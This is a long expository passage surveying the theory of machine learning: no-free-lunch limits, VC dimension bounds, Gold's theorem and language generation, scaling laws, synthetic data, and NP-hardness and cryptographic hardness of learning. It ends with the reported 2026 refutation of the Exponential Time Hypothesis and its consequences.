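The theorem also does not rule out large programs, and training produces them. A network with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 trillion bits. The code that trains it may be short, but by the time the network faces a new task, it has absorbed information from its training data. Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, assumes that the smallest program able to learn as much in 25 years as an average person does has about 400 million bits. Raj bases this figure on estimates of the useful information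 in the human genome and warns that the true figure could be very different. Raj also hypothesizes, but does not prove, that every efficient learner must start with information specific to its goals.

Legg and colleagues also prove a limit on what mathematicians can show about predictors. Some predictors can learn all sequences of complexity up to n, but once n passes a threshold, probably somewhere around 1,000 bits, no consistent formal system of a given kind can prove that any particular predictor does so. They conclude that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The lack of a proof that a powerful learner will work is therefore weak evidence that it won't.

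### Does general intelligence exist?

In December 2025, two prominent AI researchers argued publicly about whether these limits make the idea of general intelligence incoherent. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers both sides. LeCun said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to the people who have it. His example is chess, where computers with more memory and faster search easily beat the best human players.

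LeCun has also made the argument by counting. A visual system with a million on-off inputs could receive 2^1,000,000 different patterns. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort those patterns into "yes" and "no", and a brain can compute only a minute fraction of them.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted that, because of the no free lunch theorem, any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that the architecture of a general system is in theory "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", and that brains and large AI models are approximately such systems. As an example, he noted that people invented chess and built aircraft even though they evolved to hunt and gather.

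LeCun and three co-authors continued the argument two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny that people have either kind of intelligence, arguing that even if a brain could in principle run any program, its finite memory, time and attention restrict it to a tiny share of possible problems.

LeCun is right about the tiny share, and Hassabis's theoretical claim is too strong if it describes a single learner. A computer can run any program it is given, but a learner has to find the right program from examples. By Legg's argument, every computable learner fails on some computable sequence, however much time, memory and data it has. Hassabis may have meant only that the architecture could run the right program once it had one, which is true but isn't a claim about learning.

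None of this affects general intelligence if that means handling about the full range of tasks that people can. Almost all the functions in LeCun's count are patternless lists that nobody could describe or would want to compute. Hassabis's distinction is sound here, because a system can fail on nearly every conceivable function and still do everything a person does. Goldfeder and colleagues would object to calling this "general", since they consider human abilities a narrow subset. They argue that the word matters because it shapes what the field tries to build. They may be right, but that doesn't make the goal unreachable.

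Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialised systems will beat general ones, because an approach that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks gives almost none to each. This rules out universal intelligence, but people do far fewer tasks, and those tasks have a lot of structure in common. They also cite "negative transfer", in which training a network on one task makes it worse at another. So they doubt that an AI that also folds laundry could match a specialist at folding proteins, unless it developed specialised parts inside. That exception greatly weakens their argument, since a collection of specialised parts, with some way of choosing among them, could have general intelligence.

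### Counting examples with the VC dimension

The proof of the standard lower bound on how many examples a learner needs also uses no free lunch. The formula for PAC learning uses the number of hypotheses, which is infinite for a class such as all intervals on the number line. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, instead measures the richness of a class by the largest number of inputs, d, that its hypotheses can label in all 2^d possible ways. For intervals, d is 2, because an interval can contain both, either one or neither of two points, but no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one.

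In 1989, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that every PAC learner needs at least this many examples when ε is at most 1/8 and δ at most 1/100:

m = (d − 1) / (32ε)

The proof builds a distribution on d inputs that the class can label in every way. One input is very common, and the others are rare, together making up 8ε of all cases. With fewer than m examples, the learner will often see fewer than half of the rare inputs. The unseen ones make up more than 4ε of all cases, and every labelling of them is still possible. Averaged over those labellings, the learner gets half of the unseen inputs wrong, which is an error above 2ε. So for at least one target, the learner's error is larger than allowed.

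The papaya rules with 100 attributes have a VC dimension of 100. At 1% error, the lower bound is 99/0.32, or about 310 papayas. By the earlier formula, 11,450 are enough, so the real requirement lies between the two.

The range is much less informative for large neural networks. Their VC dimension typically grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, so a network with 100 billion weights would need at least about 300 billion examples for a 1% guarantee. But that number is for the worst target and distribution, and real targets may need far fewer examples.

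In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed how large the gap can be. They trained an image-recognition network on 50,000 pictures in ten categories. It learned all the labels and classified about 86% of new pictures correctly. When they replaced the labels with random ones, the same network again learned all 50,000 but classified only about 10% of new pictures correctly, which is chance. The network's design, and therefore its VC dimension, was the same in both runs, so the VC dimension cannot explain why only one run generalised.

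A likely explanation is that large networks tend to learn simple functions even though they can represent complicated ones. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a theorem by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) that gives some support to this idea. In a wide network, an unexpectedly large share of the possible weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Picking weights at random until they fit the examples would therefore tend to produce one of these simpler functions. It is not yet known whether this tendency extends to all short programs, or how much of it practical training methods share.

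### Learning a language from correct sentences

The results so far concern labelled examples or a single sequence. E. Mark Gold asked in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) what a learner can conclude from correct sentences alone. The learner knows a set of candidate languages. A teacher lists the sentences of one of them in any order, and every sentence eventually appears. After each sentence, the learner names a language. It *identifies* the teacher's language if it at some point names the right one and never changes its answer.

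Gold's impossibility proof works on a very simple family of languages whose "sentences" are whole numbers, including negative ones. Language 0 contains the numbers from 0 upwards, Language 1 those from −1 upwards, Language 2 those from −2 upwards, and so on without end. One more language, Everything, contains all whole numbers.

The teacher starts by listing 0, 1, 2 and so on. A learner that can identify Language 0 must eventually name it. The teacher then adds −1 and continues with positive numbers until the learner names Language 1, then adds −2, and so on. If the learner never names one of these languages when its turn comes, it has failed to identify that language. Otherwise, the teacher ends up listing every whole number, so the target is Everything, and the learner keeps changing its answer forever.

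In Gold's version, the candidates are all finite languages plus at least one infinite one. Standard families of formal grammars, such as the context-free grammars that describe most programming languages, generate all of these and are therefore not identifiable from correct sentences alone. If the teacher also gives examples of *incorrect* sentences, the learner can identify the language by going down a list of candidates and always naming the first one that no example has ruled out. For instance, hearing that −3 is not a sentence rules out the candidate Everything.

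Many linguists and philosophers used the theorem to argue that children must have innate knowledge of grammar. Children learn to speak even though they hear mostly grammatical sentences and parents seldom correct their children's grammar. According to this argument, children must be choosing from a restricted set of possible grammars.

The conclusion is correct but weaker than its users often wanted. A restriction on the candidates is an inductive bias, and the theorem does not imply that the bias has to be specific to language. The theorem also assumes a teacher who may present the sentences in the most misleading order. James Horning showed in 1969 that a learner can converge on the right grammar for an important family of languages if the sentences turn up at random with fixed probabilities. The absence of a sentence is then evidence against it. If −1 should turn up in one sentence out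 of ten but has not appeared in a thousand, it probably isn't part of the language.

### Speaking without identifying the language

A language model only has to produce good sentences, which is easier than identifying a grammar. For the family of number languages, for example, a generator can always output a positive number larger than any it has seen. That number belongs to every candidate language, so the generator is never wrong, even though no learner can identify all the languages in the family.

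*Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, proved that an algorithm can learn to generate sentences of a target language from examples alone if the language belongs to a known list of candidates. The list can be finite or endless, but each language on it must have infinitely many sentences. After some finite number of examples, the algorithm produces only new and correct sentences of the target language.

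The algorithm discards candidates that lack some sentence it has seen. It then searches a stretch of the list that grows with each example, and picks the last surviving candidate there that is contained in every surviving candidate before it. It outputs a new sentence from that candidate. The target eventually passes this containment test, because the examples in time rule out every earlier candidate that does not contain it. From then on, the algorithm chooses either the target or a language contained in it, so its output is correct.

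These methods can sacrifice *breadth*, the ability to produce all the correct sentences. The generator that always outputs a larger positive number never outputs −1, even when −1 is a correct sentence. The algorithm may likewise draw its sentences from smaller and smaller parts of the target language. In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2025), Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas proved that this loss is often unavoidable. For most families of languages, a large class of generators, including models that predict the next word, cannot eventually produce all the unseen correct sentences without also producing incorrect ones. If a generator's possible outputs exactly matched the target language, they would identify it, which is impossible by Gold's theorem. Full breadth becomes possible again for every list of candidates when the generator can learn from incorrect sentences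 as well as correct ones.

Later work makes the loss of coverage look smaller. Kleinberg and Fan Wei showed in 2025 that an algorithm can eventually stop making errors and still cover a substantial fraction of the target language. They measured coverage by putting all the sentences of the language in a fixed order and taking the share of the early ones that the algorithm produces at some point. They proved that the best share any algorithm can guarantee is one half. If the teacher reveals only part of the language, the guarantee shrinks in proportion, but generation remains possible.

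These theorems do not bound how many examples the algorithms need, and the algorithms cannot detect when they have stopped making mistakes. But the theorems do remove one reason for thinking that text alone cannot produce a competent speaker. Two people can also talk for years without having exactly the same grammar.

### Scaling laws and the supply of text

For actual language models, the best estimates of how much data they need come from experiments. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this formula to the results:

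L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L is the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text is partly unpredictable. This kind of relationship is called a *power law*, which here means that an error shrinks as a fixed power of some resource.

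Because the exponent on D is small, halving the part of the loss that comes from limited data takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 12, times as much text. In the PAC formula, by comparison, twice as many examples halve the error. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues re-analysed the DeepMind data in 2024 and found an exponent closer to 0.37, which reduces the factor of 12 to between 6 and 7.

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, 20 times the roughly 15 trillion Meta used to train its Llama 3 models that year. Training on that much more text would cut the data part of the loss by a factor of 2.3 under Hoffmann's formula, or about 3 with the corrected exponent.

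This constrains one route, training on ever more human text with the methods of the early 2020s. The constraint isn't a theorem, and it doesn't apply to other learners. Its constants depend on the quality of the text and the design of the network. The loss also doesn't translate directly into abilities, since a tiny improvement in average prediction may come from a skill that rarely matters in ordinary text.

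In a widely discussed paper on rare skills, *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues counted how often some 4,000 concepts appeared in the training data of 34 models that link images with text. They then compared the counts with how well the models handled each concept. Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the count, so if going from 100 to 1,000 appearances adds ten percentage points, adding ten more takes 10,000 appearances. For a concept that turns up once in a million web images, 10,000 appearances would require about 10 billion images.

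The finding explains why models of that generation were poor at recognising unusual species of plants and animals. It is a weaker limit on general intelligence than the word "exponential" suggests, because the paper measured how performance varied with a concept's frequency in web data that nobody had selected to cover rare concepts. An engineer who wants a model to recognise a rare bird can collect pictures of that bird instead of another 10 billion random images. A model may also work out an unfamiliar case from familiar parts or look it up, as people do.

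### Data that models make for themselves

Models can also write training data, but training them on their own output without any check tends to degrade them. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that when each generation of models is trained on the previous generation's text, the models gradually lose the rarer parts of the original distribution. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that the damage stays limited if each generation keeps the original human data and adds the new text to it.

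Synthetic text can even make human-written text go further. Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than a thousand models on different data mixtures for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). Training only on web text rephrased by another model was no better than training on ordinary web text. But at larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times faster.

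Such data can help because real learners have limited computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that no small program can create information about unseen data from nothing, even with the help of randomness, but their ideal predictor has unlimited computing time. A real model may have access to information without having worked out what follows from it. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page and determine which moves are best, yet people studied the game for thousands of years without finding them all. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used computation in place of human examples. It started with the rules and random moves, played millions of games against itself, and after three days won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

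Some researchers now try to do the same for learning in general. Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) trained a network only on the outputs of random programs, to teach it to find patterns in new sequences. Aditya Cowsik and colleagues extended the method in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) by letting the source of the programs evolve along with the network. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that no free lunch still applies. The artificial data do not determine the network's behaviour on unseen inputs, so some of its success must come from a bias it had before training.

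*Reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for successful outcomes, lets language models learn from data they generate themselves. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its model R1-Zero on mathematics and programming problems without showing it worked solutions. A program checked the final answers, and the model learned from its own attempts. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%. The checker also marked wrong answers as wrong, which gave the model information that a learner in Gold's theorem cannot get from a list of correct sentences.

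To test how much of this ability is new, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem before and after reinforcement learning. With that many attempts, the original models solved at least as many problems as the trained ones, which suggests that training mainly made the models more likely to use solutions they could already find. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied the same year in *ProRL*. After much longer training on more varied tasks, their model solved some kinds of problem that the original never solved in any number of attempts. The limit that Yue and colleagues found therefore seems to come from particular training runs, not from reinforcement learning itself.

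Quick, reliable checks are easiest to find in mathematics, programming and games. Where nobody can write one, the model needs human judgement or results from the world, and both are slower to collect. Self-play cannot reveal how a new drug affects patients if the answer doesn't follow from what is already known. A learner has to observe or experiment to find out, and the number of examples it needs then depends on how well it chooses what to try.

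## When learning is possible but takes too long

A learner can have all the examples it needs and still fail, because finding a rule that fits them takes too long. A small extension of the papaya rules is enough to cause this. Suppose a papaya is tasty if it is soft and orange, or small and unspotted, or heavy, smooth and fragrant. Each group of attributes joined by "and" is a *term*, and a rule that joins k terms with "or" is a *k-term DNF formula* (DNF stands for "disjunctive normal form").

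With 100 attributes there are 3^100 possible terms, so there are at most 3^300 three-term formulas. By the PAC formula, about 33,400 papayas are enough to learn one of them with an error of at most 1%, at 99% confidence, which is about three times as many as a single term takes. But if the learner has to answer with a three-term formula, no known method always finds a good one in polynomial time, and none exists unless BPP contains all of NP.

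### Proper and improper learning

Learning is *proper* if the hypothesis must come from the same class as the target, so a learner of three-term formulas must return a three-term formula. It is *improper* if the hypothesis may be any program that answers new cases in polynomial time. *Witness Encryption and NP-hardness of Learning* (Goldberg and Kabanets, 2025) calls learning "semi-proper" if the hypothesis may come from a class that is larger than the target's but still restricted. In all three settings, the learner itself must run in polynomial time.

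People who train AI systems want correct answers and seldom care what form the program takes, so improper learning is usually the relevant kind. It is also easier for the learner, which makes limits on it harder to prove.

### Hardness that depends on the form of the answer

Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988) that learning k-term formulas properly is NP-hard for every fixed k from two upwards. For three terms, the proof turns an NP-hard colouring problem into a learning problem about papayas. The colouring problem is to give each dot in a drawing one of three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour.

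Each dot gets its own attribute. For each dot, the learner sees a tasty papaya that has every attribute except that dot's. For each line, it sees a bad papaya that has every attribute except those of the line's two dots.

If a colouring in red, green and blue exists, a three-term formula that fits also exists. The red term requires the attributes of all dots that are not red, and the green and blue terms work the same way. A red dot's papaya lacks only that dot's attribute, which the red term does not require, so it passes the red term. A line's papaya lacks two attributes of different colours. Each term requires at least one of them, so the papaya fails all three.

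Conversely, any three-term formula that fits gives a valid colouring, in which each dot is coloured according to a term that its papaya passes. Suppose a line joined two dots of the same colour. The term they share could not require either dot's attribute, and it could not forbid any attribute, because every attribute is present in at least one of the two tasty papayas. The line's bad papaya would then pass the term too, so the formula would not fit.

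To solve the colouring problem with a proper learner, we give it examples drawn at random from these papayas and require an error smaller than one divided by the number of papayas. The learner must then label every papaya correctly, and its formula gives the colouring.

A larger hypothesis class removes the difficulty. "Soft and orange, or small and unspotted" is the same rule as "(soft or small) and (soft or unspotted) and (orange or small) and (orange or unspotted)". Any three-term formula can likewise be rewritten as a list of requirements, each with up to three alternatives. With 100 attributes there are about 1.3 million such requirements. The learner can treat each as a new attribute and use Valiant's elimination method, striking out every requirement that some tasty papaya fails.

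This method needs more data: about 92 million papayas by the PAC formula, instead of 33,400. It also makes roughly 10^14 checks, which would take about a day and a half at a billion checks a second. Pitt and Valiant's theorem still holds, because the final list of requirements need not match any three-term formula, so nobody can use it to find a colouring.

A similar result holds for neural networks. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1992), Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with n inputs, two hidden nodes and one output node. Each node takes a weighted sum of its inputs and switches on if the sum passes a threshold. They proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any choice of weights gives every training example its correct label. The network always has three nodes, and the difficulty comes from the growing number of inputs.

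They also describe a network that is hard to train as it stands but easy to train in a richer form. Its output depends only on whether its two hidden nodes agree. They agree when two weighted sums of the inputs, each minus its threshold, are both positive or both negative, so that their product is positive. Expanding that product gives a weighted sum of the inputs and of the products of pairs of inputs. A single node that receives those pairwise products as extra inputs can therefore compute the same output, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time.

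Roi Livni, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Ohad Shamir saw a related effect in experiments in 2014. They labelled examples with one random network and trained others to reproduce the labels. Training worked much better when the new network was larger than the original. Engineers routinely build networks larger than a task strictly requires, so proper hardness is weak evidence against their approach, though it does rule out approaches that require an answer in a particular form.

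### Ciphers as learning problems

Allowing the learner a larger class of hypotheses does not remove a limit on improper learning, because the learner could already return any efficient program. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved limits of this kind in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1989). One of their arguments uses RSA, a widely used encryption system.

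An RSA public key consists of a number N, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e. To encrypt a message, which is a number below N, the sender raises it to the power e and keeps the remainder after dividing by N. The key's owner decrypts the result in the same way, using a secret exponent d. In a toy version with N = 33, e = 7 and d = 3, the message 5 becomes 14, because 5^7 = 78,125 leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 33. Decryption recovers the 5, because 14^3 = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5.

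The argument then has four steps:

1. Anyone with the public key can make labelled examples. They pick random messages, encrypt them, and label each encrypted message "odd" or "even" according to the original. The example above is 14, labelled "odd".
2. A small circuit computes these labels, because it can have d built in. Kearns and Valiant make its work easier by adding repeated squares of the encrypted message to each example. For 14 these are 14, 31 and 4, all of them remainders after division by 33. Decryption multiplies some items on the list, here the first two: 14 × 31 = 434, which leaves 5. The secret is which items to multiply.
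3. An efficient learner for such circuits would return some program that labels new encrypted messages correctly nearly every time.
4. Werner Alexi and colleagues had already shown that anyone who can predict the last bit of RSA messages slightly better than chance can efficiently recover whole messages.

So an efficient learner for these circuits would break RSA, whatever form its hypothesis took. The circuits can be shallow, with only a fixed number of layers of threshold nodes like those in Blum and Rivest's network.

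A real key may have 2,048 bits, which allows about 2^2048 secret exponents. By the PAC formula, about 142,000 examples are enough to learn the labelling with 1% error. An attacker could generate that many on a laptop, so a lack of data is not the obstacle.

RSA is one instance of a general connection between cryptography and learning. A *pseudorandom function* is a small program, run with a secret key, whose answers no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. No efficient learner can predict those answers even slightly better than chance, because the learner would then be such a test. Goldberg and Kabanets trace this observation to Valiant's 1984 paper on PAC learning. They also describe a converse by Avrim Blum, Merrick Furst, Kearns and Richard Lipton, who showed in 1993 that breaking private-key cryptography is possible exactly when a certain average-case version of PAC learning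 is easy.

Cryptographic hardness is stronger than NP-hardness in one respect. Cryptographers need a typical key to be secure, so a learner fails on typical targets in the class, not just on rare worst cases. But the targets are ciphers, designed to leave no usable pattern, and people cannot learn to decrypt RSA from examples either. A system could fail at this and still have general intelligence. To show that the result is an obstacle to general intelligence, one would have to show that some ordinary human skill is as patternless to a learner as a cipher.

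Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could break RSA in polynomial time. In 2006, Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov instead based the hardness of improper learning on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody knows an efficient quantum method for solving these problems. Their result applies to learning networks like Blum and Rivest's, except that the number of hidden nodes grows as a small power of the number of inputs.

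### Hardness from random puzzles

In *From Average Case Complexity to Improper Learning Complexity* (2014), Amit Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz set out to prove that simpler classes are hard to learn, including some for which cryptographic methods seemed unable to prove this. They started from random puzzles, each a long list of random conditions on n yes-or-no variables. When there are far more conditions than variables, almost certainly no assignment of the variables satisfies them all. They assumed that, if each condition involves enough variables, no polynomial-time method can tell such a puzzle from one that has a solution.

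Each condition in the puzzle becomes an example, with labels chosen so that those from a random puzzle are fair coin tosses. If the puzzle has a solution, that solution determines a function that predicts every label, so a learner for a class containing that function should return an accurate program.

If the puzzle is random, the learner's program can't get nearly all the examples right. A learner that runs in polynomial time can only write a program of polynomial length, which is too short to match a much longer list of coin tosses. So one can run the learner and test its program on all the examples. If the program gets nearly all of them right, the puzzle has a solution, and if it gets about half right, the puzzle is random. An efficient learner would therefore give an efficient way to tell random puzzles from solvable ones, which the assumption rules out.

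The argument applied to DNF formulas whose number of terms can grow with n. Three-term formulas are easy to learn improperly, but the general class is not if the argument's assumption holds.

In 2015, Sarah Allen, Ryan O'Donnell and David Witmer found methods that contradicted the original assumption for some types of condition. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz had meanwhile rebuilt the result for DNF formulas on a narrower assumption, which concerns only random K-SAT (3-SAT with K alternatives in each condition instead of three). The narrower assumption survived, but this is a reason for caution about average-case assumptions, which have usually withstood fewer years of attempts to disprove them than P ≠ NP has.

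### Why NP-hardness has not reached improper learning

Pitt and Valiant needed to assume only that BPP does not contain NP, while Kearns, Daniely and their co-authors needed stronger assumptions. A proof that improper learning is NP-hard would be much neater, but nobody has found one that doesn't rely on extra assumptions.

Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao explained part of the difficulty in 2008. A proof would presumably translate each 3-SAT problem into sets of examples and use the learner's answers to solve the problem. They showed that one natural kind of translation, in which the examples do not depend on the learner's earlier answers, would settle a major open question in cryptography by proving that *one-way functions* exist if some NP problem is hard on average. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical outputs, and most cryptography depends on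 them.

Nobody knows how to prove that. "Pessiland" is Impagliazzo's name for the hypothetical world in which NP is hard on average and one-way functions do not exist. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) mentions a more optimistic name, "Learnabilica", because efficient methods would exist there for many average-case learning tasks.

The barrier concerns proofs and is no reason to think improper learning is easy. It also doesn't cover every possible proof. Goldberg and Kabanets point out that it assumes one translation that works for every polynomial limit on the size of the learner's program. A proof could use a different translation for each limit, perhaps a slower one for larger programs.

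### Hirahara's theorem and what followed

Hirahara got closer to improper learning by letting the learner answer with any program, of any running time, as long as it is not much longer than the shortest good one. The input to the problem is a size s and a circuit that generates examples of n bits, each with a yes-or-no label. It is NP-hard, under randomized reductions, to tell these two cases apart:

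- **Yes:** some polynomial-time program of size s labels every example correctly.
- **No:** every program of size up to s × n^ε is right with probability at most 1/2 + 2^(−n^(1−δ)).

Here δ can be any positive constant, so programs in the second case do barely better than coin tosses. These programs may exceed s by a factor of at most n^ε, where ε equals 1/(log log n)^O(1) and shrinks towards zero as n grows. If ε were exactly 1/log log n, with logarithms to base 2, the factor would be about 25 for examples of a million bits. The theorem does not cover improper learners that return a program n or n² times as long as the shortest one.

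The gap matters a great deal because long programs do well in both cases. Solving linear equations produces a parity rule (whether the number of ones among chosen bits is odd or even), and a learner that only has to predict labels can use this rule without checking whether a shorter program exists.

Hirahara observes that widening the gap from a factor of n^ε to 1.01n would settle another famous open problem by proving that NP is hard on average if it is hard in the worst case.

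Goldberg and Kabanets later extended the theorem from programs to ordinary circuits, with a similar size gap. They also proved that improper learning is NP-hard, with no limit on the length of the hypothesis, in two less standard settings, one of which involves circuits that can look up bits of a long random string.

Goldberg and Kabanets's main result connects learning with *witness encryption*, which locks a message so that anyone who can solve a given puzzle can read it, and nobody can if the puzzle has no solution. They encrypt random bits with such a scheme and label each encrypted bit with its true value. If the puzzle has a solution, a small circuit with the solution built in predicts every label, but if it has none, no efficient program beats chance. A learner could therefore be used to determine whether any puzzle in NP has a solution, which makes improper learning NP-hard if witness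 encryption is possible. They also proved the converse for learning stated as a problem of telling these two cases apart. Cryptographers have candidate witness encryption schemes but no unconditional proof that any of them is secure.

In June 2026, Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets, in *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*, proved NP-hardness for a more demanding version, in which every possible input can appear among the examples. Their proof needs two assumptions. The first is that programmers can scramble a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from. The second is that no single system for proving logical formulas has proofs nearly as short as those of every other system. They say an unconditional proof for improper learning is currently out of reach.

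Hirahara and Nanashima studied the remaining gap for short programs. They use a number ℓ to measure how complicated the source of examples is, and ask a learner to estimate the length of the shortest program that gets nearly all labels right. NP is hard on average exactly when estimating this length to within a factor slightly below ℓ is hard on average. One-way functions exist exactly when the estimate is still hard to within a factor of a constant times ℓ. Closing the small gap between these two factors would rule out Pessiland, but they warn that this will take new ideas because their method is already near its limit.

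### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Every hardness result in this area rests on some unproved assumption, so the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026 raised the question of which results still stand. Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed the hypothesis in 1999. Trying every assignment in a 3-SAT problem with n variables takes 2^n steps, and researchers had found faster methods that take about 1.31^n. The hypothesis was that such improvements have a limit, meaning that for some constant c above zero, no method solves every 3-SAT problem in 2^(cn) steps.

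The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) covers longer conditions. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) states it formally as the claim that for every ε above zero there is a k such that k-SAT requires 2^((1−ε)n) steps. Roughly, this means that when conditions are long enough, no algorithm is much faster than trying every assignment.

Models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found algorithms that refute both. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time for any fixed length of condition as

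2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The fraction log log n/√log n approaches zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any positive constant c. The algorithms count all the solutions, although the refutation only requires deciding whether one exists.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains how Anthropic's version works. The algorithm restates the count as a sum over a network of K nodes, in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits. Adding up all the possibilities directly would take 2^B steps, where B is the total number of bits. The algorithm avoids this by rewriting the tests for whether two nodes agree on their shared bits as a sum of simpler terms, some with minus signs. Each term is quick to compute in its own way. The algorithm then merges nodes into groups and repeats the process on the smaller network.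 Each extra level squares the number of nodes the algorithm can handle and multiplies the exponent per bit by about 1/√2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√log K, which accounts for the square root in the running time.

Growth is *subexponential* when the exponent grows more slowly than n. At n = 10,000, a method that took 2^√n steps would need 2^100, or about 10^30, while one that took 2^n would need about 10^3010. The new algorithms save far less than this hypothetical method. With logarithms to base 2 and the unknown constant set to 1, their exponent at n = 10,000 would be about 10,200, so they would take longer than trying every assignment.

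Majdoddin improved Anthropic's algorithm and estimated that, for general 3-SAT, it would overtake the best existing methods only at around 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. Majdoddin also proved, under a simplified model of the costs, that no algorithm in a class including Anthropic's can beat the best existing methods for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. Practical solvers are therefore no faster than before.

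### What lost support

Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports Anthropic's estimate that more than 800 published papers relied on the hypothesis. A typical theorem in these papers has the form "if ETH is true, then this problem takes at least so many steps". Such a theorem remains true, but it no longer gives a reason to believe its conclusion. The same goes for results based on SETH, many of which concern problems that can be solved quickly. One example is the claim that no method for finding the fewest edits that turn one text into another can be much faster than the standard one, which takes time proportional to the square of the texts' length.

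Much of this work needs only small repairs. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to a weaker hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. It implies that no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithms do not contradict it, because √log n grows more slowly than any power of n. For finding a round trip through all the points of a flat map, the old lower limit on the exponent was proportional to √n. Under the weaker hypothesis, the limit is n^c for any fixed c below 1/2. The hypothesis is too weak to separate exponents as close as n and n log n. The paper also lists even weaker hypotheses in case this one fails.

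The savings are small enough to disappear when some problems are translated into others. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, showed that they carry over to any problem whose solutions a standard kind of machine can check in t steps, so that the problem can be solved in time subexponential in t. But a problem with n unknowns may need more than n steps to check. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples in which the chosen points of a network must all be connected. Expressing that condition in SAT takes about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n cancels the savings.

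NP-hardness is unaffected because it is defined by translations between problems and does not depend on how fast anyone can solve them. Whether P ≠ NP also remains an open question.

The new algorithms also don't contradict the assumptions behind the hardness results for learning described above. Pitt and Valiant, Blum and Rivest, and Hirahara need only assumptions of the P ≠ NP type. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz assume that no *polynomial-time* method works on random K-SAT. Kearns and Valiant assume the same about breaking RSA, and subexponential methods of factoring the RSA modulus N were known long before their paper. Even the 2026 result of Goldberg and colleagues, which assumes security against attacks that take up to 2^(n^c) steps for some small c, is compatible with an attack as slow as the new algorithms.

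A few results close to learning did assume ETH. In 2022, Caleb Koch, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan used a randomized form of ETH to prove that properly learning decision trees, which test one attribute after another, takes more than polynomial time. In 2023 they proved the task NP-hard, even for a learner that can request the label of any case it chooses, so the conclusion no longer depended on ETH by the time ETH failed. Rahul Ilango's proof that finding the smallest formula for a given function is hard also assumed ETH. Whether that result holds under a weaker hypothesis depends on how much its translation enlarges the problem.

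Impagliazzo told AFP that the refutation does not threaten computer security. In the French version of the interview, AFP's *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA ?*, he added that later work might force people to strengthen encryption and could expose data they protected years ago. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) relays an account by Ryan Williams of MIT, one of the experts OpenAI asked to review the proof. Williams had asked early on about encryption, and OpenAI replied that it had checked and was reasonably confident that nothing broke. The same article mentions an attack that Anthropic's Claude Mythos developed in July 2026 on a simplified version of AES, a standard cipher. The assumptions used here concern how the computation an attack needs grows as keys get longer, so an attack on a simplified cipher or a particular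 key length does not refute them.

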